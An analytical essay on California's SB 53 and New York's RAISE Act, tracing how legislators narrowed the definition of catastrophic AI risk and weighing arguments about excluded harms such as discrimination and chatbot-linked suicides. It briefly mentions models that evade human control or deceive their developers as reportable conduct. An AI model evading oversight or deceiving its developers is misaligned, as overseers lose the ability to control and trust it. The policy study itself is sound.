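The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades someone's control. A billion-dollar attack that people directed throughout would therefore have met only the July definition. This may be the most important narrowing, because it excludes a kind of large, sudden attack.

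Legislators tightened the rule for other crimes as well. They replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so a model whose operator checks on it occasionally could fall outside the definition. They also replaced serious or violent felonies with murder and assault, which removed arson and kidnapping from the definition. Naming murder added little because it was already a serious felony.

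Under the July amendments, a developer would have had to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities as well as for catastrophic risks, and tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one. A model that could give expert-level help with a chemical weapon would have triggered a report even if the developer thought an attack with more than 50 victims was unlikely. By September, legislators had made dangerous capabilities part of the definition of catastrophic risk and removed the reporting requirement.

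They also cut back the list of critical safety incidents. In July it included any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged property. Both now count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A state official testified that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. Under the older wording, OpenAI might have had to report it, depending on whether the intrusion damaged rights in money or property.

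### The recorded reasons for narrowing SB 53

In September the committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Its examples included tightening the definitions, adding exemptions, removing models below the computing threshold, shortening the list of incidents, dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The committee did not record who asked for each change. It printed an extract from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which were still asking for amendments and objected to the focus on large companies, the treatment of businesses that modify someone else's model, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. The extract doesn't mention the single-incident condition, but the groups were responding to the September text, and by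 then legislators may already have given them what they wanted on the definition.

The committee's other reason was marginal risk, an idea it took from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. After the veto, Newsom had commissioned that report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group advised policymakers to ask whether AI models create risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. The committee argued that the listed kinds of conduct passed this test because each would previously have required expert knowledge.

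That argument works well for biological weapons and advanced hacking, but less well for extortion and theft, which people have always committed without much expertise. It also doesn't justify requiring the harm to come from one incident. A model that cheaply defrauds a million people could add greatly to existing risks, even though each fraud is small.

### What happened to systemic risks

The California Report sorts AI risks into three categories, following the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Assembly committee set out the same categories. Malicious use includes disinformation and voice-cloning scams as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include false output, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include job losses, invasions of privacy, and dependence on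 a few models whose flaws could disrupt hospitals or banks all at once.

The Legislature left systemic risks out of SB 53's findings, which attribute catastrophic risk to "both malicious uses and malfunctions". They were already missing on 8 July, before the summer's amendments. Legislators knew about them, since the committee described their possible effects on inequality, democracy and human rights in both of its analyses. Neither analysis explains the omission.

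This scheme classes bias as a malfunction and disinformation as a malicious use, and the findings kept both categories. The law leaves out discrimination and disinformation because its definition covers only a few dangers from each category, not because the findings dropped another category. The committee noted that bias, deepfakes and privacy violations had already had real-world effects, and it called loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors "less-established". The Legislature therefore required companies to assess mainly the less-established risks.

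### How New York came to adopt California's wording

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, with a definition closer to SB 1047's. The act also used the term "critical harm" and barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of it, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a human did it, would be a crime under New York's penal law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. *RTFB the RAISE Act* reproduces the text of the second condition.

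That second route covered far more crimes than California's list, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident. The automated scam would easily have qualified. A prosecutor might also have argued that 100 suicides encouraged by one chatbot counted, because in New York it is manslaughter to recklessly cause a death or to intentionally help someone die by suicide. That argument would have been difficult, since the law did not specify how to judge a model's recklessness or intent. Biased hiring would still not have qualified, because employment discrimination is generally a civil wrong.

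The June text, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, was stricter in other ways about what counted. Harm inflicted by a human counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The bill introduced in March, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, had required only that the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely. For the route based on crimes, it had also required only that human intervention be "limited". New York's legislators had therefore begun to narrow the definition before the governor became involved.

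The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition. This mostly widened the law's coverage of sudden attacks by lowering the casualty threshold, replacing the three conditions for human-inflicted harm with "materially contribute", and making evading control a separate kind of conduct. But it sharply narrowed coverage of cumulative harm by adding the single-incident condition and reducing the range of crimes to California's short list. It also removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk.

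When Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she wrote in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and that she had agreed clarifications with the legislature. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. Clarity and a common standard with California are therefore documented aims. The passages of the memorandum that DWT quotes do not address accumulated harm. New York seems to have acquired the single-incident condition simply by copying California's sentence, and so adopted the results of a compromise between California's legislators and their opponents.

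Some sources still cite the older New York figures. Hunton, for example, gives the threshold as 100 or more people, a figure from the bill that passed in June 2025 that is wrong for the law taking effect in January 2027.

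## The case for a narrow scope

Supporters of SB 53 mostly argued for a law about catastrophes and said little about why it should leave out other harms. Senator Scott Wiener acknowledged in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), that people were also nervous about algorithmic discrimination, rapid job losses and chatbots that try to persuade children to kill themselves. He described catastrophic risk as the part his bill dealt with.

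During the fight over SB 1047, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill, said it targeted "a very narrow group of developers", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Kagan was describing who would have to comply rather than which harms the bill covered. Anthropic (2025), which endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law, praised it for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates. The company wanted more detail about evaluations, power for regulators to update the rules, and attention to the risk that the computing threshold would miss some powerful models, but it did not suggest adding another kind of harm.

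It is harder to tell whether the RAISE Act's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, favored a narrow scope. Their June 2025 bill left out discrimination, but it did not require the harm to come from a single incident.

Six arguments support a narrow scope. Wiener and Anthropic made some of them explicitly, and others follow from how legislators designed the laws.

### Damages cannot undo a catastrophe

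Usually the law lets people sue after a company has harmed them. This works if money can make up for the harm and the company has enough to pay. Neither is true of an engineered epidemic, so a developer has to look for that danger in advance.

If an epidemic killed 20,000 people and courts awarded $5 million for each death, the damages would come to $100 billion, or 200 times the yearly revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. A company with $1 billion in assets loses everything whether it owes $1 billion or $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

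People can already sue over smaller harms. Wiener told Lawfare (2024) that existing law allowed people to sue AI developers, and that this liability was far broader than anything in SB 1047. Even Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message, reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The best reply is that lawsuits often fail for widespread harms too, though for different reasons. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that a model scored her, let alone that it gave similar applicants higher scores. Her loss may also be too small to interest a lawyer. Some interaction harms, such as suicide, are also as irreversible as any epidemic.

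An analogy that the committee took from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports this reply. The report uses the example of tobacco companies hiding what they knew about lung cancer to show why companies should disclose their risk assessments. But smoking kills people one at a time over decades, so a disclosure law limited to single incidents would not have made a tobacco company reveal what it knew.

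In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar comparison, complaining that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. But the rules for sandwich shops mostly prevent ordinary food poisoning. The first argument is therefore a good reason to cover catastrophes but a much weaker reason to exclude other harms.

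### Discrimination depends on how someone uses the model

One employer might use a model to summarise CVs, while another uses the same model to rank applicants and rejects the bottom half unread. Whether either employer discriminates depends on its data, its criteria and how its staff use the output, all of which the employer controls and the developer usually can't see. If legal duties should fall on whoever can carry them out, the duty to prevent discrimination belongs with the deployer.

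Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said when he interviewed Wiener that he thought it perfectly reasonable for a state to regulate how people use AI in renting or hiring, but not how companies develop frontier models. California legislators had also treated the two subjects separately. In February 2024, Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* described a proposal, endorsed by Microsoft and Workday, on automated tools for decisions such as hiring and credit, and another from Wiener on the most powerful models.

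However, some of the bias may come from the model. If a model has learned to rate people with certain names as less competent, that bias affects every employer who uses it, and none of them can inspect its training data. The developer could test for this once, but a business with 30 employees probably couldn't test for it.

The argument would also rule out duties that both states already impose. Whether a model contributes to a chemical attack depends on how someone uses it, yet both states place duties on the developer for that risk. A defender of the narrow scope can answer that a terrorist will ignore any legal duty, while an employer can be found and has reason to comply. That difference shows that deployers should have duties, but not that developers should have none.

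### Thresholds are easier to apply when someone can count them

A company that faces penalties needs to know in advance what the law requires. People can count deaths and dollars, but "societal harm" has no agreed unit or limit. On this view, a law should cover only harms that a company and a court would measure the same way.

Business groups wanted even more certainty than SB 53 offers. In their joint letter on the bill, they asked for a "brightline threshold" for whistleblower reports because they considered the existing standard, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, inherently subjective. They would presumably object more strongly to a duty to report on the erosion of public trust.

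The numbers in the definition can be used to decide whether a past disaster was large enough to qualify, but they are less helpful before a release. The developer must then judge how likely its model is to contribute to more than 50 deaths, and the statute sets no probability threshold.

Discrimination, however, has established measures. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool accepts 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the ratio is 70 per cent and the tool fails. The test measures one employer's results, so a developer would need realistic test data to apply it to a general model. Even so, it is more precise than "foreseeable and material". The argument is therefore strong against a duty to assess "societal harm" in general, but weak against one that names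 a particular harm and a way to measure it.

### A short list protects scarce expertise

Testing whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen takes people who know both virology and AI. If there are few such people, and each new legal duty takes up some of their time, legislators should limit the duties to the gravest risks. Neither Anthropic nor Wiener's office made this argument in their September 2025 statements, but it follows from the laws' focus on a few extreme dangers.

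This argument is weakest in assuming that different tests compete for the same people. Checking a hiring tool for racial bias is work for statisticians and employment specialists, not virologists. Money and managers' time are more easily diverted, but the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

The shortage is more plausible on the government's side. New York's DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September, and it will soon have a framework to review from every large frontier developer. If each framework also covered discrimination, manipulation and emotional dependence, a small staff might review all of it poorly. That would be a better reason to phase in new duties or give the office more people than to exclude those harms permanently.

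### A narrow bill can pass

Each subject added to a bill gives more companies a reason to oppose it, which makes a veto more likely, and a vetoed bill protects nobody. A legislator who wants some protection soon should therefore propose a narrower bill.

Wiener learned this from SB 1047. He published an outline in 2023 and texted it to investors and technologists, who hardly responded. The bill drew little public discussion for about three months after he introduced it in early 2024. Then a few prominent accounts on X attacked it. Wiener says both opponents and supporters came to describe the bill as far more sweeping than it was. He amended it heavily, including its rules on open-source models and shutdown controls, but Newsom still vetoed it.

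Senator Scott Wiener began SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. He added the transparency rules only after Newsom's working group had reported. Johnson reported in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. The Center for AI Safety judged in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 than SB 1047 because the new bill only required transparency.

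This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because both bills were about catastrophes and differed mainly in what they required developers to do. SB 1047 would have imposed liability, required shutdown controls, and barred some releases. Its defeat suggests that light duties pass more easily than heavy ones, but it is little help in judging whether a transparency law that also covered discrimination would have failed.

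Colorado's May 2026 repeal of its algorithmic discrimination law is better evidence for a narrow scope, though the repeal also makes it riskier to leave discrimination to laws about deployers. SB 53's narrow subject also did not protect it from lobbying. San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had weakened several of the bill's provisions before Newsom signed it.

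### Compelled reports and the First Amendment

The most technical argument for a narrow scope concerns whether the law would survive in court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects companies too, so a company can challenge a law that makes it write a risk assessment. The state's chances of winning depend largely on what kind of speech the law compels. The table follows Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

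| What the company must say | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information, such as a lawyer's fee terms in an advertisement | Little more than a reasonable basis for the rule |
| Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Opinions on controversial public issues | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it ("strict scrutiny") |

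The NetChoice case concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which required online businesses to write an assessment for every service that children were likely to use. The businesses had to consider eight matters, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", and plan how to reduce any risks before children used the service. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued to stop the law.

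Smith and two colleagues held that the assessment requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled speech by requiring businesses to give their opinions on what might harm children. The state pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the First Amendment can apply even when only the government hears the speech.

They also found that the law turned businesses into censors. The state's example was a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. Smith answered that to judge whether this is a risk, a business must form an opinion about which material on eating disorders is harmful, and must then keep that material away from children.

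The judges next rejected the idea that these assessments were ordinary commercial speech. The reports were not advertisements, they addressed controversial public issues beyond the company's own products, and businesses had no clear economic motive to write them. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and the requirement failed because California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, educating parents and using existing criminal laws. The ruling was preliminary, so the judges decided only that NetChoice was likely to win. In a later appeal in the same case, the Ninth Circuit noted that the requirement was still blocked.

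Less than three weeks after the first ruling, the same judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in another opinion by Smith. The case concerned California's AB 587, which required large social media companies to tell the Attorney General how their terms of service defined and dealt with hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The companies also had to report statistics on the posts they flagged, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*.

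This duty also failed in court, although it only required companies to report. Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) quotes the judges' holding that every report would reveal a company's opinion on contentious issues. Even a company that declined to define a category had to report that decision. The judges again applied strict scrutiny, as Law Commentary's *California Law Making Social Media Companies Report “Terms of Service” Enjoined* explains.

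#### Why a wider duty might be more exposed

If a state required developers to assess whether their chatbots damage public information, they would have to decide which claims about vaccines or immigration were misleading, much as AB 587 made social media companies explain what they counted as disinformation. To assess manipulation, they would have to distinguish it from persuasion. If the state also required developers to reduce these risks, it would be pressing them to change what their chatbots say on disputed subjects.

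SB 53 mostly covers dangers that everyone agrees are bad, such as a model helping someone make a nerve agent. People may disagree about whether a given model can provide that help, but that is mainly a technical question.

The reach of this reasoning is disputed. The law professor Eric Goldman, who filed a brief in the case, predicted in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) that the NetChoice ruling would help invalidate other laws that require impact or risk assessments, including laws on AI. The effect would extend well beyond AI, since the National Law Review counted 18 state privacy laws that require assessments for some risky uses of data.

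The best reply to the constitutional argument is that the opinion supports a narrower reading. Smith wrote that making businesses measure and disclose certain risks from their services "might not create a problem". He objected to California singling out the risk of children seeing disfavoured speech. He expressly left open whether the state could require a more limited assessment of design features that prolong children's use of a product, or of how a product collects sensitive information about them.

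A state could therefore widen the duty in some directions more safely than in others. A requirement to publish a hiring tool's selection rates by race and sex would mainly involve reporting statistics. A requirement to assess features that make users return to a chatbot late at night would resemble the assessment that Smith left open. A requirement to assess disinformation would be much harder to defend. The two cases give legislators a good reason to leave disinformation out of these laws, but a much weaker reason to leave out discrimination.

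#### Why SB 53 is not immune

SB 53's basic transparency report should survive a legal challenge, because it contains facts such as a model's release date and the languages it supports. The frontier AI framework and the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more vulnerable, because they are not advertisements and they contain predictions and judgements about which dangers are serious and which safeguards are adequate.

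Some of those judgements are controversial. The Assembly committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the danger from rogue or deceptive AI. A developer that considers this danger fanciful could argue that California is forcing it to discuss the subject on the state's terms. After the NetChoice ruling, the state would not fully answer that argument by pointing out that the summaries on internal use are confidential.

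Rozenshtein raised this problem with Wiener and suggested the defence that developers would mostly be reporting what they had already done, and that one with no safety policy could say so. Wiener agreed that a company could comply by admitting it had no policy. But the statute tells a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework, so the largest developers may not have this option. Even if they do, AB 587 let companies report that they had no definition, and that did not save the law.

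Wiener answered more broadly that if safety disclosures violate the First Amendment, the financial filings that companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission might too, a conclusion he considered ridiculous. He knows from experience that courts may disagree with him. As a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, he passed a law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, and the city had to repeal it because it was losing in court.

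Even under strict scrutiny, California would still have a better case than it had against NetChoice. Preventing mass death is about as compelling as a government interest can be, and content filters and parental education can't reveal whether a model can help make a biological weapon. New York's position is less certain because neither ruling binds its federal courts, which are in a different circuit.

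### The view that states should leave frontier models to Congress

Some opponents of SB 53 would go further and keep states out of this area altogether. Johnson reported that the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted a national policy instead. One of their reasons is cost. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. Some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult.

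Rozenshtein's reason is that decisions affecting the whole country should belong to Congress, and how a company builds its next model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California. California can regulate the leading companies largely because they happened to set up there. His argument is constitutional in spirit, though he accepts that no current law stops California. He thinks states should handle matters such as data centres and the use of AI in hiring.

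This would almost reverse the present scope of state law, leaving discrimination and other harms from use to the states and catastrophes to Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a similar division on the same panel. He wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to take on catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, because he thinks states have had to step in where Congress has not acted.

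Wiener gives the same answer. He points out that Congress has never passed a general law on data privacy or net neutrality, and that a state may protect its residents by setting rules for companies that do business there. He would welcome a strong federal law but not a weak one that also blocked the states. By February 2026 he was recommending SB 53 itself as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Anthropic also preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. In December 2026, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

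The complaint about inconsistent rules is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act than against state AI laws in general, because New York copied California's definition and a developer can write nearly the same framework for both. The complaint would become stronger if states widened the scope, because two legislatures can easily agree that a nerve-agent attack with more than 50 victims is a catastrophe but are much less likely to agree on what counts as manipulation.

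## The case that widespread harms go unevaluated

Direct criticism of SB 53 and the RAISE Act for leaving out widespread harms is scarce, and some groups that campaign against such harms supported the laws. Accountable Tech, which lobbies for tighter control of large technology companies, welcomed the RAISE Act and urged Governor Hochul to sign it. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) presented California's bill as a chance to avoid repeating the "grave harms" that unregulated social media had done to children. Like the comparison with tobacco, the comparison with social media fits the law badly, because social media mostly harmed children one at a time.

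Eight Californian members of Congress asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which he did. They wrote that the bill focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers while "largely ignoring" misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Senator Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism", with some reason, since the members wanted the bill stopped, not widened. But SB 53 leaves out the same harms, so the complaint applies to it too, whatever the members' motive.

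Among critics of the enacted law, Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, came closest to criticizing its definition of catastrophic risk. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) called the definition's thresholds for casualties and damage too high, but her concern was the employees who might report a danger.

The rest of the case comes from people who were writing about a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a New York bill against algorithmic discrimination, the EU's AI Act, or how to test AI systems in general, rather than about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Their arguments are relevant to both laws but don't show that these writers oppose either one.

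### Many small harms

Suppose a chatbot's mistaken tax advice costs 50 million people $30 each. Their combined loss is $1.5 billion, above the $1 billion threshold in both laws, but hardly anyone would sue over $30. The developer doesn't have to assess this risk, because the losses don't come from a single incident and bad advice isn't a type of conduct the laws list.

The Greenlining Institute (2025), a Californian group that works on racial equity, explained why harms like this are hard to see. Its example is a Black woman who gets poor or even harmful advice from a mental health chatbot. The developer or a regulator could learn almost nothing from her experience alone about how to improve the model. If a state agency collected many such reports, it might find that the training data lacked suitable material on Black women's mental health. The institute therefore wanted to let consumers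 report problems to a state database.

California and New York accept reports from the public only about critical safety incidents, which do not include a single bad counselling session. Under both laws, however, an event can matter because of what it reveals about a model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a model's deception of its developer can be reportable before any harm has followed. Pooling small complaints would also help reveal problems with a model, though the state would have to sort through far more complaints than it does incident reports.

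Models themselves can also change gradually. Commenting on the same draft report, the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology observed in *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025) that a developer may release a series of updates that are each too minor to need their own system card but together change the model considerably. It suggested reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases.

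### How large the totals might be

In October 2025, OpenAI published the best-known estimate of users in distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, which implies about 1.2 million people a week.

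The company called this an initial analysis and warned that small changes in method could alter the result a great deal, because such conversations are rare. For example, if OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. Outsiders can't check the result because they don't have the conversations.

The estimate also does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal for other reasons, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble. A federal health survey found that about 1.4 per cent of US adults had made a suicide plan in 2023. That figure covers one country over a full year, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly one, but it gives a sense of how common the problem is without any chatbot.

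The estimate does show how many people a small flaw could reach. If the chatbot's answers made matters worse for one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million users, that would be 120 people a week, compared with 1,200 helped if its answers benefited one in 1,000. OpenAI could investigate by comparing users who received different versions of the model, but neither state's law requires it to.

#### Lawsuits over deaths

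Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI in August 2025. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. According to The New Republic, OpenAI responded that he "misused" the chatbot. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

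In an earlier case, filed in 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

These cases are evidence that chatbots have taken part in some very harmful conversations, but we can't tell from them how often this happens. A family sues only if it finds the conversations and a lawyer willing to take the case, and a complaint is one side's account. Suicide usually has several causes, so it is hard to say how much a chatbot contributed, even with the full conversation.

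#### Tests of discrimination in hiring

Researchers can measure discrimination more cleanly, because they can change an applicant's name and keep everything else the same. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned identities to about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs and had five widely used models score them. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. The researchers calculated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

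Any one applicant could hardly notice a gap of that size. But if employers used such scores on a million applications from the disfavoured group, the gap would cause 10,000 to 30,000 of them to fail.

The experiment involved no employer, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The direction of the bias also varies. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. The models then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 per cent. So a developer would learn little about what happens at a particular company from one test with one form of instruction.

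The models should also be compared with what they would replace. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. A distinctively Black name cut the chance of a reply by about two percentage points, close to the gap An and colleagues estimated for language models. The two studies measured different outcomes, but they give no reason to think models are much worse than people. The evidence from hiring is therefore fairly weak by the marginal-risk test that California's legislators applied to SB 53.

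A model could do more damage at the same average rate of discrimination if most employers used it. Kline and colleagues found that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies, so an applicant who met prejudice at one company could often be treated fairly at another. With a shared model, she might meet the same bias everywhere. Neither law requires anyone to find out whether enough employers rely on the same few models for this to happen.

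### Whether companies measure what the law leaves out

SB 53 makes large developers follow their frameworks and review them every year, so they have to keep testing for weapons and cyberattack risks. A manager who wants to test the same model for racial bias has no such deadline to cite, so that test is easier to cut when money is short.

The Center for Democracy & Technology made a more general version of this argument. It said evidence about AI would develop too slowly unless policymakers acted, and that voluntary promises were unreliable because companies abandon them under competitive pressure. One of its examples was Google, which had promised to publish a report with every significant new model but failed to do so.

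The omission also affects employees, because SB 53's whistleblower protections would normally not cover an engineer who discovered that a model marked down Black applicants. Luskin contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal financial law, which protects people who report in good faith and sets no monetary threshold. She acknowledges that California's ordinary law on wrongful dismissal gives AI employees significant rights.

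It is harder to show that SB 53 has drawn staff or data away from work on other harms, since it has applied for less than a year. Companies were already choosing a narrow range of risks to assess before it applied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that considers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic and new, and whose effects are either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up slowly would be unlikely to meet the last condition. The developer left out persuasion without saying why, and the reviewers gave it 10 per cent for justifying its exclusions. The statutes may therefore reflect the companies' priorities more than they shaped them.

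OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users are suicidal is evidence against the claim that widespread harms go unevaluated. The company published it two months after the Raine family sued and before SB 53 took effect, and neither law required it. Lawsuits and bad publicity may well have been enough to make OpenAI measure. But they can also discourage a company from measuring, because its figures could help the next family that sues, and a legal duty would require it to measure anyway.

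A harm left out of the two laws can still be illegal under other laws. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a manager or a model screened them. The New Republic notes that California already has laws on employment discrimination, deceptive AI in elections and nonconsensual deepfakes. *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, the American Innovators Network's campaign document against the RAISE Act, makes the same point about New York's consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws. It also objects that the act would do little for children or consumers, which is close to the critics' own complaint.

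This fully answers the concern that SB 53 or the RAISE Act permits discrimination, but only partly answers the argument about measurement, because a ban on discrimination doesn't by itself show how often a model discriminates.

Adding harms to the definition might not produce much more information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that nothing in the law stops a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks. Under a wider definition, the company could announce the same about discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that vague demands for openness produce "transparency-washing", token disclosures that take developers little effort, hold nobody to account, and use up political will and regulators' time. A bare duty to assess "societal harm" would invite such disclosures,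 while a duty to publish a named test in enough detail for others to repeat it would be much harder to meet with general reassurances.

### Who can test a general-purpose model

A hospital that pays for access to a model can test it on its own patients' questions. But it usually can't see how the model behaves with other customers, and the developer may change the model without much notice. State officials are in a similar position, and only OpenAI could have produced the October estimate.

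Several critics conclude that developers should share the burden of testing for ordinary harms. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act* (2023) that developers shouldn't be able to use a standard legal disclaimer to avoid responsibility. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supports the New York AI Act, a bill against algorithmic discrimination that the state Senate passed on 12 June 2025. The bill would require companies that develop or use AI systems to commission regular independent audits, as EPIC counsel Kara Williams explained in testimony supporting it (EPIC, 2026). In the findings of the New York State Senate's *S. 1169--B*, the sponsors say that developers and deployers together should bear the burden of proving that AI products do no harm.

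Industry groups reply that the businesses that adapt and use a model know more about the risks in their own setting than the developer does. The Disruptive Competition Project, a policy site run by a technology trade association, argued against the RAISE Act that these businesses can also create new risks by disabling safety features or using a model in unforeseen ways, so putting every obligation on the developer would be ineffective. But it accepted that developers should have to give these businesses enough information to meet their own duties. A developer that has never tested for bias has little of that information to give, so even this opponent's position seems to require some testing.

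*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2023) offers a more useful division. It assigns tests of what a model can do mainly to the model's developer, tests of what happens when people use it mainly to whoever builds the application, and studies of its effects on society mainly to governments and other public bodies.

Under this division, the critics' argument is strongest for emotional dependence and self-harm, because OpenAI both develops the model behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so there is no separate deployer to blame or rely on. For hiring, the developer could test how its model scores otherwise identical résumés, but each employer would still have to check its own results. For the erosion of public trust, the developer has valuable data on how people use its model but no special ability to judge the effect on trust.

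Even if developers should test for discrimination, SB 53 may not be the right law to require it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that policies on algorithmic discrimination concern a meaningfully different set of systems and actors, and so need different rules about whom they cover. A résumé-scoring tool can be biased even if it falls far below the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. If California added discrimination to SB 53 without changing that threshold, the law would cover the largest models but miss many of the tools that employers buy.

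Leaving discrimination to a separate bill is risky because such bills also fail. California's AB 2930 would have required AI developers to assess their systems and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department, with fines of $25,000 per violation. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, withdrew it in 2024 after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. The New York AI Act was still a bill when EPIC testified for it in January 2026, a month after Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

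### Harms that deaths and dollars do not register

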